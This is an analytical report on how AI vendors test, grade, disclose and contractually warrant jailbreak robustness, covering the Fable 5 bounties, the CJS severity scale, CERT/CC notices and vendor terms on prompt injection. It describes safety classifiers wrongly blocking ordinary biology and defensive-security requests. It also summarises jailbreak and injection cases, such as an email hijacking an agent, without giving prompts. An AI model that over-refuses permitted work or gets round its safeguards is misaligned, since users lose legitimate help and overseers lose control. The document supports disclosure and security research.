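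An hour of testing by a beginner is worth much less than an hour by an expert, as in Gray Swan's injection competition. AISI's experts made progress against Fable 5 within hours. A bounty that pays only for success also gives people little reason to persist against a hard target. Anthropic seems to have run into this problem, since it switched its private bounty to hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged.

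Anthropic had used bounties in this way since 2025, when it introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first tests, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public, and a participant found a universal jailbreak within a week. The prototype's test result was therefore weak evidence of how robust the more usable version would be.

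By January 2026, a later version of the method had withstood over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, as CNAS notes. The Fable 5 bounty applied the method to hacking tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. These tasks are closer to the misuse Anthropic fears, but success is harder to define for them than for a list of ten questions.

Buyers would learn more from the time it took to find a first universal jailbreak than from a report that none was found. AISI's red-teamers once needed minutes to find one and later needed several hours, which shows progress even though the safeguards eventually failed each time. Anthropic comes close to making such a claim in the Fable 5 card, where it expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It specifies an attacker and a rough duration, but not what would count as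 failure. A sceptic could therefore cite AISI's jailbreak, which took hours, as a refutation, and Anthropic could reply that the jailbreak did not extend to long agent tasks.

### The safety margin and its price

After the controls ended, Anthropic explained why it considered the Amazon finding minor. Its classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A wider margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and Fable 5's was the widest of any Anthropic launch.

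In this scheme, a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, so it gets past the classifier but does little or no harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The distinction is sensible, but the vendor draws the boundaries, so it has an easy reply to any report. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding in the card of "multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", though Anthropic may have meant only reports made after the launch. The Firefox exploit from Trajectory Labs looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak too, but its target was Opus 4.8, so it does not contradict Anthropic's statement. Anthropic already had a list of tasks that the safeguards should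 block. If it had given that list to an outside body before the launch, others could have checked which category a new jailbreak belonged to.

Because of the margin, the classifiers block some harmless requests. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of those sessions were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 involved a real attempt at misuse and the classifiers triggered in 5% of all sessions, at most one flagged session in 500 would be a real attempt. Wrongly blocked users are inconvenienced less than they would be by an outright refusal, because Opus 4.8 answers instead.

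The average also doesn't show which users the safeguards affect most. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely get an answer from Fable 5 about their own field. Security workers complained that they could not get help with basic defensive tasks. Moussouris argues against "trigger-happy guardrails" because the bugs remain whether or not a defender's model is allowed to look for them.

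The new classifier flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so buyers can't compare the share of harmless requests blocked before and after the change.

### "Over 99%" and "extraordinarily strong"

The claim that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases is more precise than the claim about 1,000 hours, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the cases were. Anthropic does not say how many cases it ran, whether they repeated the same prompts or used new variations, or whether anyone revised the attack after a block. Anthropic would need about 300 independent cases with no failures, or about 775 with three, to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

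Anthropic had published a better-specified figure in the card. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on a browser engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. With a named benchmark and a run count, another tester could try to reproduce the result. But nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs, so the figure measures detection more than robustness.

Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it applies to only one technique. An attacker might still succeed by varying the technique or repeating it until it worked, though Anthropic's monitoring might detect the attempts first. Anthropic could have had the figure checked without releasing the cases by letting Amazon's researchers rerun their own attack and publish the count.

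The benefit of the fix is also unclear. Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon report showed nothing that weaker models couldn't do, blocking the technique removed little danger. The fix matters more if officials were right to worry about what the technique might make possible on harder code.

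Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This judgment deserves some weight because CAISI has technical staff and no obvious reason to flatter the company. It has no product to sell, and it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls.

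CAISI's verdict that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement, which reports it without a success rate, a number of hours or a description of the attacks. By then both sides had reasons to settle the dispute, and in the same announcement Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and computing power for testing. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, so safeguards can be "extraordinarily strong" in this sense and still fail against a known technique. Anthropic does not say what result would have led CAISI to a different verdict.

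## Who decides whether a reported jailbreak counts

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were minor, although US officials had treated one of them as a national security risk. In July it published a draft severity scale so that vendors and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A vendor therefore can't truthfully claim that its model has no jailbreaks, but it can claim that nobody has found a severe one. Whether anyone can refute that claim depends on who decides what counts as severe.

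### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership (Quartz, 2026). The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) and CJS-1 (low) up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

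The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
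| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get an initial level, which they may raise but not lower. Anthropic says they might raise it, for example, because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response on its own, no fix is expected soon, or the jailbreak could become much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

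The ban on lowering the level stops a vendor from arguing for a lower one after adding up the scores. But a vendor that grades its own jailbreaks still chooses the scores, and a single score can end the grading at CJS-0. If the grader decided that a well-known technique gave attackers nothing new, the technique would be rated CJS-0 even if it worked on the first try for many kinds of attack.

Disputes will therefore probably be about capability gain, as the one over Amazon's report was. Anthropic had found that weaker models could do what the report showed, which suggests a score at or near zero. Officials were worried about what the underlying model could do, which suggests a higher score. The two sides could have used the scale to find where they disagreed, but not to decide who was right.

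Because the discoverability axis gives secret techniques lower scores, a vendor can reduce a jailbreak's score by keeping the finder quiet, and a researcher who publishes a technique makes it more severe by definition. It makes sense to treat a secret technique as less urgent, since attackers can't use what they don't have, but a low score for secrecy also assumes that nobody else will find the technique independently.

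### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a great many Java programs used. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have given attackers something new and very dangerous, so its capability gain is high. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same kind of jailbreak has zero capability gain. Scoring stops there, and the rating is CJS-0.

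The example also helps explain why graders may raise the initial level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which could have kept the total low even in 2021, although an attacker who alone knew about Log4Shell would hardly have needed a second vulnerability. Anthropic specifically mentions a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as grounds for a higher level.

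A baseline that moves in this way tracks real harm better than a fixed one would. If a free scanner finds a flaw in seconds, a model that also finds it adds little danger, and blocking the model mostly inconveniences defenders. But according to IT Brief New Zealand's account of the draft, a jailbreak can count as severe even when another tool exists, if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs.

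Because the baseline moves, however, a robustness claim may survive only because the vendor was slow to grade a report. Suppose a vendor claims that nobody will find a jailbreak of CJS-3 or above within six months of a model's release. A researcher reports one in the first month, but the vendor doesn't grade it until the fifth, after a rival has released a model that can do the same things. The jailbreak now adds less capability beyond what other tools offer, so it may score below CJS-3. The claim should therefore specify that a jailbreak is scored against the tools available on the day it was reported.

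The verdict also depends on other vendors' safeguards. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include a rival's easily jailbroken model. Some models are easy to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, also ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". If the weakest model sets the baseline, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may score low. That score is reasonable as a measure of danger to the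 world, but it would mislead a buyer who wants to know whether the vendor's own safeguards worked.

The baseline can also rise gradually. Suppose each new model is 1.5 times as useful to attackers as the last, and people jailbreak every one. Each jailbreak adds only modestly to what attackers already had, so none scores very high. But after five generations, attackers have a tool more than seven times as useful as the one they started with.

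A vendor could avoid most of these problems by naming the baseline in its claim, for example by listing the tools and models available on the release date. Graders could use that fixed list to decide whether the claim had failed, and the current baseline to decide how urgently to respond. The list would slowly become outdated, but this matters little if the claim lasts only six months.

Not everyone agrees that a jailbreak is less serious when other models are also vulnerable. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bounty company 0DIN, proposes a score that rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects. Anthropic's scale instead measures what an attacker gains by getting through one defence. A technique that broke ten models to reveal something already in textbooks would score well on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's.

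### What CVSS can and can't teach

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, owns CVSS, which has reached version 4.0, according to Intigriti. It maintains the formula but doesn't rule on individual scores. The vendor, the person who found the flaw and a public database may each publish a score for the same flaw, and these scores sometimes differ.

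CVSS therefore has no final judge either, but its scores normally come with a short code that records the rating for each component. Readers can see whether two graders disagree about, say, how much access the attacker needs. A vendor that publishes a CJS level could also publish the four axis scores and the baseline it used, since outsiders could dispute little about a "CJS-1" on its own.

CVSS has also had problems that a jailbreak scale may repeat. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score measures a flaw's theoretical severity and does not measure whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected system. It cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC as the basis for federal agencies' repair deadlines. Another system, EPSS,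 estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

Anthropic's draft improves on CVSS in one way, because capability gain and discoverability both depend on the world outside the model. But it ignores where the buyer uses the model. In an example from Resilient Cyber, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Buyers would have to adjust for this themselves, and most organisations never did so with CVSS.

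The other worry is who runs the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer one run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the argument is good. It would apply equally to software companies that score their own flaws, as some do.

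Vendors still seem to decide. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which include Anthropic's three partners named in the summer. A scale shared by six competitors is harder for any one of them to skew in its own favour, since each has some interest in seeing the others' jailbreaks graded strictly. But they also share an interest in a scale that rates few jailbreaks as serious.

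### Whether vendors accept reports at all

A severity scale helps only if somebody receives the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as AI vendors. It found no public channel for reporting flaws at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

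These figures describe the wider industry better than they describe the largest developers. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms. But a company with a channel can still refuse reports of jailbreaks. The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
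|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, so the 27% acceptance rate represents just three companies. Still, nearly every policy that mentions model extraction accepts reports of it, perhaps because extraction threatens the vendor's own property. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and at least Anthropic's has changed since.

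The vendors' reasons for excluding jailbreaks vary in quality. Google argues that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but instructions for breaking into a hospital network can harm other people. Google also says that jailbreaks may be impossible to fix completely, and OpenAI says that some issues "cannot be fixed directly". Those are good reasons not to promise a fix, but a vendor can accept a report without promising one. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. Some such filter is necessary, but a jailbreak that works one time in five is still useful to an attacker who can try it fifty times.

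A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its reporting programme, or has no programme, will hear of few jailbreaks, so its statement that it knows of no serious one is weak evidence that none exists. A claim about known jailbreaks should include an explanation of how outsiders could have reported one.

### Confidentiality and legal protection

Researchers who do find a reporting channel often have to accept the vendor's terms. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write from experience that developers listen but "contest severity", decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. FAR.AI tests models for many frontier developers before release, so developers presumably take its reports more seriously than most. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the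 safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

This testimony comes from two people with a stake, since they want an independent body to take over much of the work, but the terms they quote are the vendors' own. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms bar them from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

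Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected vendors, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the older channel to outside pressure after the government restricted Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risk. But severity could also explain it. Leaked details about weapons could do more lasting harm, because defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it but can't patch the human body against a nerve agent. That is a reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but not to ban people from saying that somebody once found a jailbreak and the vendor fixed it.

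Legal protection for researchers is also inconsistent. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But a safe harbour may not cover research that the same policy puts out of scope, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Testing for harmful answers can also break the vendor's usage rules. A careful researcher might therefore decide not to test the model, and the vendor would receive fewer reports.

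Vendors may also prefer not to know about risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting risks, since a written record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this fear explains any particular vendor's silence, which could also result from an overworked safety team.

### Deadlines and the CERT/CC notice

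Software researchers dealt with unresponsive vendors by setting deadlines. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes whether or not the vendor is ready. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. The vendor can still dispute the severity, but the public eventually sees the finding and can judge for itself.

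AI vendors rarely accept such limits for jailbreaks. According to Piao and colleagues, 65% of the policies that mention AI commit to a timetable for responding to reports, compared with 31% of the others. But these are promises to reply to reports or resolve them, and the wording ranges from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible".

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has applied its usual process to jailbreaks at least once. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) names eight affected services for one technique and seven for the other, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC notified five vendors on March 6, 50 days before it published on April 25. It notified Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, which gave X 17 days.

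In the only vendor statement included in the notice, DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. DeepSeek thus accepted that someone had got past its restrictions. The notice lists its status as "not affected" by the first technique. For Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, the notice lists the status as unknown and includes no statement. Elsewhere it reports that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but it doesn't identify the changes. A reader can't tell from the notice which services were still vulnerable on the day it was published.

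CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low severity on its own, but considered the risk higher because the same technique worked on so many services. This reasoning is closer to 0DIN's view than to Anthropic's. On the CJS scale, which Anthropic published more than a year later, a jailbreak would be CJS-0 if it gave attackers nothing beyond what other tools offered, however many services it affected.

The notice was still a modest success. Seven competing companies heard about the problem from one source, none could veto publication, and buyers learned that the problem existed. An NDA with one vendor could have prevented all of that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that current bounty terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second vendor about a jailbreak that also works on the second vendor's model.

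### Publishing the attack itself

The best argument for secrecy is that anyone can copy a jailbreak by pasting a prompt, whereas exploiting a published software flaw may still take considerable skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. They agree that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks before the vendor has had time to fix them.

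A fix may not end the danger either. Google has argued that dealing with jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and a published technique could help attackers find a variation that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a vendor block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These positions are compatible because a vendor can deploy a new filter quickly while the underlying weakness remains. A deadline would not protect users who have downloaded open-weight models, since the vendor can't update those copies.

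An AI vendor can update a hosted model for everyone at once, which makes shorter deadlines feasible. It also weakens the case for publishing technical details. Publishing a flaw in installed software gives customers a reason to install the patch, but users of a hosted model receive the fix without doing anything.

To judge whether the vendor's claim held up, users need the date of the report, the model version, the kind of harm, the severity scores and the time the fix took, but not the prompt itself. A vendor could publish all of this without helping attackers much, and would lose only the ability to keep a failure quiet. If the people who found jailbreaks have signed NDAs, a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak could already be false without buyers knowing.

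Unlike a summary, full publication lets other people rerun the attack and check the vendor's fix. A trusted third party could provide most of that benefit in private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports on a common scale, notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. The clearinghouse would also publish figures for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. In the meantime, they want vendors to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A vendor could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the overrulings would appear in published statistics.

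Secrecy also risks driving researchers elsewhere. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some jailbreakers already post their findings on X instead, and Anthropic has acknowledged that without legitimate, well-paid channels, finders may be tempted to sell them. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It lets people report a jailbreak without first accepting a vendor's terms, but it still depends on vendors choosing to respond.

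## What contracts and warranties promise

A vendor can accept a jailbreak report, fix the problem and still owe nothing to a buyer who lost money in the meantime, depending mainly on the contract. A warranty is a contractual promise about a product that gives the buyer a remedy if the promise proves false. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from a third party's lawsuit. The standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain both, but none of their warranties mentions resistance to attack.

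### What the standard terms warrant

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It provides the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free.

OpenAI promises more. In the version of its services agreement that the US government approved on April 30, 2026, it warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Its commercial agreement of May 2025, since replaced by a version dated January 1, 2026, contained the same sentence. The two versions with this warranty otherwise provide the services "as is".

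OpenAI also disclaims any guarantee that its services will meet a customer's requirements or that it will correct defects. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), an entry in a database of companies' terms, counts similar clauses on 292 of 352 platforms. The entry defines "similar" loosely, since one of its examples is a Netflix clause about picture quality, but AI vendors are clearly not unusual in making broad disclaimers.

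Google disclaims every warranty that its agreement doesn't expressly give. In the May 2026 terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Warranties*, Google also makes no representation about the "specific features of the Services". Google Cloud does warrant for one year that its Premium Software, which customers install themselves, will perform in material conformance with its documentation. If it doesn't, Google will repair it, replace it or refund prepaid fees. In Google's public-sector agreement, Google Cloud warrants for 60 days that services will perform substantially as its written materials describe.

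| Vendor | Promise about performance | Limit on damages | Third-party claims it defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| OpenAI | Services match the documentation | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Google Cloud | One year for Premium Software | At most $25,000 for previews | Intellectual property |

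In its 2025 cloud terms, Microsoft warranted that each online service would meet its service-level agreement, which mostly concerns availability. Amazon that year provided its services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty that content would be secure. Both companies capped damages at roughly a year's fees and offered to defend customers against some copyright claims over AI output.

### Whether a system card is part of the contract

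The integration clause in Anthropic's terms limits the agreement to listed documents and any others incorporated by reference, and it replaces all other understandings about the services. The listed documents include the usage policy, the data processing addendum and the pricing page, but the terms don't mention system cards. A buyer would therefore struggle to argue that the attack success rates in the Opus 5 system card are contractual promises.

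OpenAI's agreement has a similar clause, but its warranty refers to documentation, which OpenAI defines as documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is a public document about the product, so it could qualify on a plain reading. In the software trade, however, "documentation" usually means technical manuals. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also support this narrower meaning, because in them OpenAI tells customers to follow "the applicable documentation" and names the site that holds its developer guides.

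The broad reading seems weaker to me, but a court might still accept it, because OpenAI wrote the definition and courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Anthropic's terms rule out that argument by treating neither side as the drafter.

Suppose the broad reading is right and a bank relies on OpenAI's reported score of 97.13% against indirect injections for GPT-6 Sol. An attacker then hijacks the bank's agent with an email. This doesn't breach the warranty, because the score implies that 2.87% of attacks succeed. If the bank runs 1,000 injections of its own and 100 succeed, OpenAI can reply that the bank used different attacks. Only a much worse result on the original test would clearly show that the service doesn't match the card, and OpenAI holds that test. So even if the card is part of the contract, it gives the buyer little protection unless its claim is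 falsifiable.

Vendors can also change their documentation. OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card within a week, so a buyer who relies on a card should record which version it read.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can get more reliable protection by negotiating a robustness promise into the contract. OpenAI's order form prevails if it conflicts with the rest of the agreement, so a promise written there would override the general terms. A promise in the buyer's own purchase order would not, because OpenAI declares the terms of such orders void. Anthropic accepts individual amendments only if they are in writing and signed by both parties.

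### Express warranty and puffery

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. But a statement of opinion or mere praise, which lawyers call puffery, creates no warranty.

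In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine Corp.* (1980), a much-cited case, a federal appeals court treated a seller's claim that its photocopiers were of high quality as puffery. It also treated the claim that testing had shown the frequency of repairs to be "very low" as puffery, because this was not specific enough. The court found that the statements that the machines could not cause fires and that the seller had tested them were assertions of fact, which could be warranties.

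By analogy, "our most robust model yet" is probably puffery unless the vendor names a benchmark. Google DeepMind's statement that training "significantly" improved Gemini's resistance resembles the claim that the frequency of repairs was "very low". Anthropic's report of no successes in 720 attempts is an assertion of fact, but only about that test. Cat Wu's claim to have "pretty much" mitigated every attack falls between fact and sales talk.

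The court also asked whether the seller was stating a fact the buyer didn't know, or giving an opinion on something the buyer could judge equally well. This favours AI buyers, who usually can't repeat a vendor's tests. However, the photocopier buyer had bought several times, and the court noted that a statement might be a warranty in an early sale but not in a later one, after the buyer had learned the truth. A bank that renewed its contract after reading about a successful attack would therefore have a weaker case than one that signed before the attack.

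The legal test is therefore close to the test of falsifiability. A vendor that publishes an exact rate takes a greater legal risk than one that calls its model "highly robust", so a cautious lawyer may delete the details that would make the claim useful.

Disclaimers reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Under section 2-316 of the code, a general disclaimer can't cancel an express warranty if the two can't be reconciled. If a seller promises that a copier won't catch fire, for example, a clause disclaiming all warranties doesn't cancel that promise. But this protection matters only if the promise is part of the contract. When the parties have signed a complete written agreement, the parol evidence rule usually stops either of them from adding earlier promises to it. An integration clause, which states that the written agreement is complete, therefore does more than the words "as is" to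 keep a system card's claims from becoming warranties.

The code applies to goods, and access to a hosted model looks more like a service, so a court might apply these rules only by analogy or use general contract law instead. An integration clause doesn't normally protect a seller who lied. The California Supreme Court, whose state's law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with most commercial customers, held in *Riverisland* (2013) that the parol evidence rule doesn't exclude evidence of fraud. A buyer could therefore still sue a vendor that invented a test result, but would have to prove that the vendor knew the statement was false or made it recklessly. False signed statements about security carry separate penalties.

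There may never be a public ruling on whether a system card counts as documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI both send most commercial disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private. If an arbitrator decided that a published robustness claim was false, other buyers might not hear about it. US government customers are an exception, because their disputes with OpenAI follow the Contract Disputes Act, and the boards and courts that decide those cases publish opinions.

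### Who pays after a successful attack

Suppose a bank pays a vendor $200,000 a year, and an injected email makes the vendor's agent leak customer records, costing the bank $5 million. Even if the bank proves a breach of contract, the usual liability cap lets it recover only $200,000, or 4% of the loss. If the attack came one month into the contract, the cap might be only about $17,000, the amount the bank had paid so far.

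The bank might recover even less, because Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude indirect losses. Anthropic counts lost profits, business, goodwill and data as indirect losses. OpenAI lifts the exclusion if it has failed to follow its own published security measures, but the overall cap still applies except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Those security measures probably wouldn't cover the leak anyway. The security obligations listed in OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms* included multi-factor authentication for employees, logging, restricted access and incident response, which protect OpenAI's systems from intruders. An indirect prompt injection doesn't require breaking into those systems, because the model reads the attacker's text through a channel that the customer has opened.

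The same superseded terms disclaimed any warranty that use of the services would be "secure". The newer agreements omit that word but contain a more specific disclaimer, which says OpenAI is not responsible for customer or third-party content, including "security failures" that it causes. An email or web page containing hidden instructions fits that description well. OpenAI's lawyers may have been thinking of more ordinary problems, such as a faulty plug-in, but the words seem to cover the main risk of giving an agent access to a mailbox.

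OpenAI's service terms, updated on November 13, 2026, also make customers responsible for what agents do. This responsibility, set out under the heading "Dots and Agentic Features", covers "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must supervise the agent in proportion to the possible consequences and monitor their accounts if it makes payments. If the service terms and the main agreement conflict, the service terms prevail.

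This allocation makes some sense. The bank, not OpenAI, decides whether its agent can read strangers' email and send money in the same session, and whether large transfers need human approval. But the bank can't retrain the model or inspect the classifier, so making it responsible for every action also makes it pay for failures that only OpenAI could have prevented.

Google has moved in a similar direction. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that in October 2026 Google extended its restrictions on customers to cover AI agents and required customers to indemnify it for breaches involving agents. If an attacker hijacked a customer's agent and used it against someone else, Google might therefore expect the customer to pay for Google's defence. It is unclear how the clause would apply to a customer who was also a victim.

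### Why copyright gets better cover

The vendors promise far more about intellectual property. Anthropic will defend customers against third-party claims that their authorised, paid use of the services, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property rights. The liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity, and OpenAI's indemnity for output is also uncapped. Google Cloud says customers get its generative-AI indemnities automatically, although its April 2026 list covered only named services and generally available versions of models such as Gemini.

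These promises have conditions. OpenAI won't cover output if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features, changed the output, or should have known it was likely to infringe. It also excludes beta services. A vendor could attach similar conditions to a robustness promise. For example, Anthropic's browser result for Opus 5 applies only with auto mode on, so a promise based on it could lapse if the customer turned auto mode off.

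The copyright indemnities weaken the argument that vendors can't accept uncertain liabilities. Vendors began to offer them when nobody knew how courts would treat AI training, and the possible damages were large. But copyright claims are easier to manage than attacks. A copyright owner has to identify itself and sue, the vendor controls the defence, and the case may take years. An attacker can strike many customers in one night, and each customer may lose different data.

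Customers also seem to have demanded copyright cover before they would buy. If enough of them demanded cover for prompt injection, vendors might find a way to offer some.

### Changes, previews and shutdowns

A robustness promise about one model is worth little if the vendor can replace the model. OpenAI's 2025 commercial agreement lets it update its services but requires it to notify customers if an update "materially reduces" functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, with 30 days' notice. It is unclear whether robustness counts as functionality. Successful persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for Fable 5.1, but the newer model may have been more useful for ordinary work. A customer might also need more than five days to discover such a change.

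The US government obtained better terms. A material reduction in OpenAI's services takes effect for a government customer only if that customer expressly consents, and OpenAI must refund unused fees if it discontinues a service. The standard terms are evidently negotiable, at least for a large enough buyer. But even the government's terms contain no promise about attacks.

Anthropic's customers can terminate at any time, but its terms give them no special right to leave when a model changes. Google must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or a material function, according to ConductAtlas. But it may change or withdraw Google Cloud previews without notice. It provides previews "as is" and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Google often releases new models as previews, so buyers may have the least protection while a model is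 new and outsiders have had little time to attack it.

Safety measures can cause losses too. Anthropic may suspend a service if there is a risk to the service, if the law prohibits providing it, or if providing it would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A customer on these terms who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 would probably have had no claim. The customer could argue that the government had barred only foreign nationals, so Anthropic wasn't prohibited from serving Americans. Anthropic could answer that it had no reliable way to tell Americans from foreign nationals.

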